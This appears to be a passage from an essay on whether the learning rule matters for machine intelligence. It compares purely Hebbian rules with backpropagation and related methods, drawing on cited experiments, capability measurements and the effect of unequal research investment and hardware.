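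Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, goes further and proposes four levels of vertebrate intelligence, those of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins). Wack attributes the differences between them to the architecture that produces and distributes feedback signals. The learning rule still matters in this proposal, which assumes that all four kinds of brain learn from feedback.

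The second premise has the same problem. Equilibrium propagation can replace backpropagation because it provides nearly the same gradient, but rules that provide different information are not interchangeable. In Hua and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy under backpropagation varied by 19 percentage points across five architectures. Replacing backpropagation with a purely Hebbian rule lowered accuracy by 33 points in one of those architectures and 37 in another. The data were the same, so in this case the rule mattered more than the architecture.

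A purely Hebbian rule also limits which objectives a network can be trained on. For example, its hidden layers can't be expected to learn to serve next-word prediction, because prediction errors never reach them. Architecture, data and objective may well matter more than the choice of learning rule, as long as the rules being compared all carry a good teaching signal.

Learning rules that reach the same training accuracy may not produce the same intelligence, because the resulting systems can generalize differently from what they learned. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a strongly Hebbian term left training accuracy intact but removed the hierarchy needed to extend a new fact about oaks to pines.

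### Has Hebbian learning had a fair chance?

Systems trained by backpropagation are now far more capable than any known purely Hebbian system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was about an hour for the best models in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. The best purely Hebbian systems classify small photographs, store sequences or learn tiny vocabularies.

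Researchers have put more work into backpropagation than into the rules it is compared with. At the panel, the investor and computer scientist David Siegel said that companies tend to bet on one approach and keep improving it, while universities move between ideas and lack the means to scale them up. Backpropagation has benefited from that steady improvement, with researchers refining architectures, optimisers and data for it over many years. They often test other rules in networks designed for backpropagation.

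Hardware adds to the imbalance, since the machine a method runs on can make it look slow. Graphics processors are fast partly because they apply the same weights to many examples at once. Hinton pointed out that fast weights lose this advantage because each example has its own set. He thought they might become useful on different hardware, such as a machine that uses physical conductances as weights.

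Past results also show that more work can improve the alternatives to backpropagation. Redesigning the network around the SoftHebb rule nearly doubled its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and predictive coding with small nudges now almost matches backpropagation on ImageNet.

Predictive coding caught up with backpropagation by delivering a better teaching signal to the hidden layers. SoftHebb improved without such a signal, but it still reached less than half of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, even in an architecture designed for it. More investment would probably narrow that gap, since better architectures and more unlabelled images could make the learned features more useful. Investment could also produce good Hebbian memories for larger systems, or chips that learn with very little energy.

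Unequal investment may explain much of the gap between today's Hebbian systems and the leading language models, but equal funding from the start would not have supplied the information that a purely Hebbian rule leaves out. Without that information, hidden layers can't adapt to the task, and for tasks like parity a bigger network is no practical substitute.
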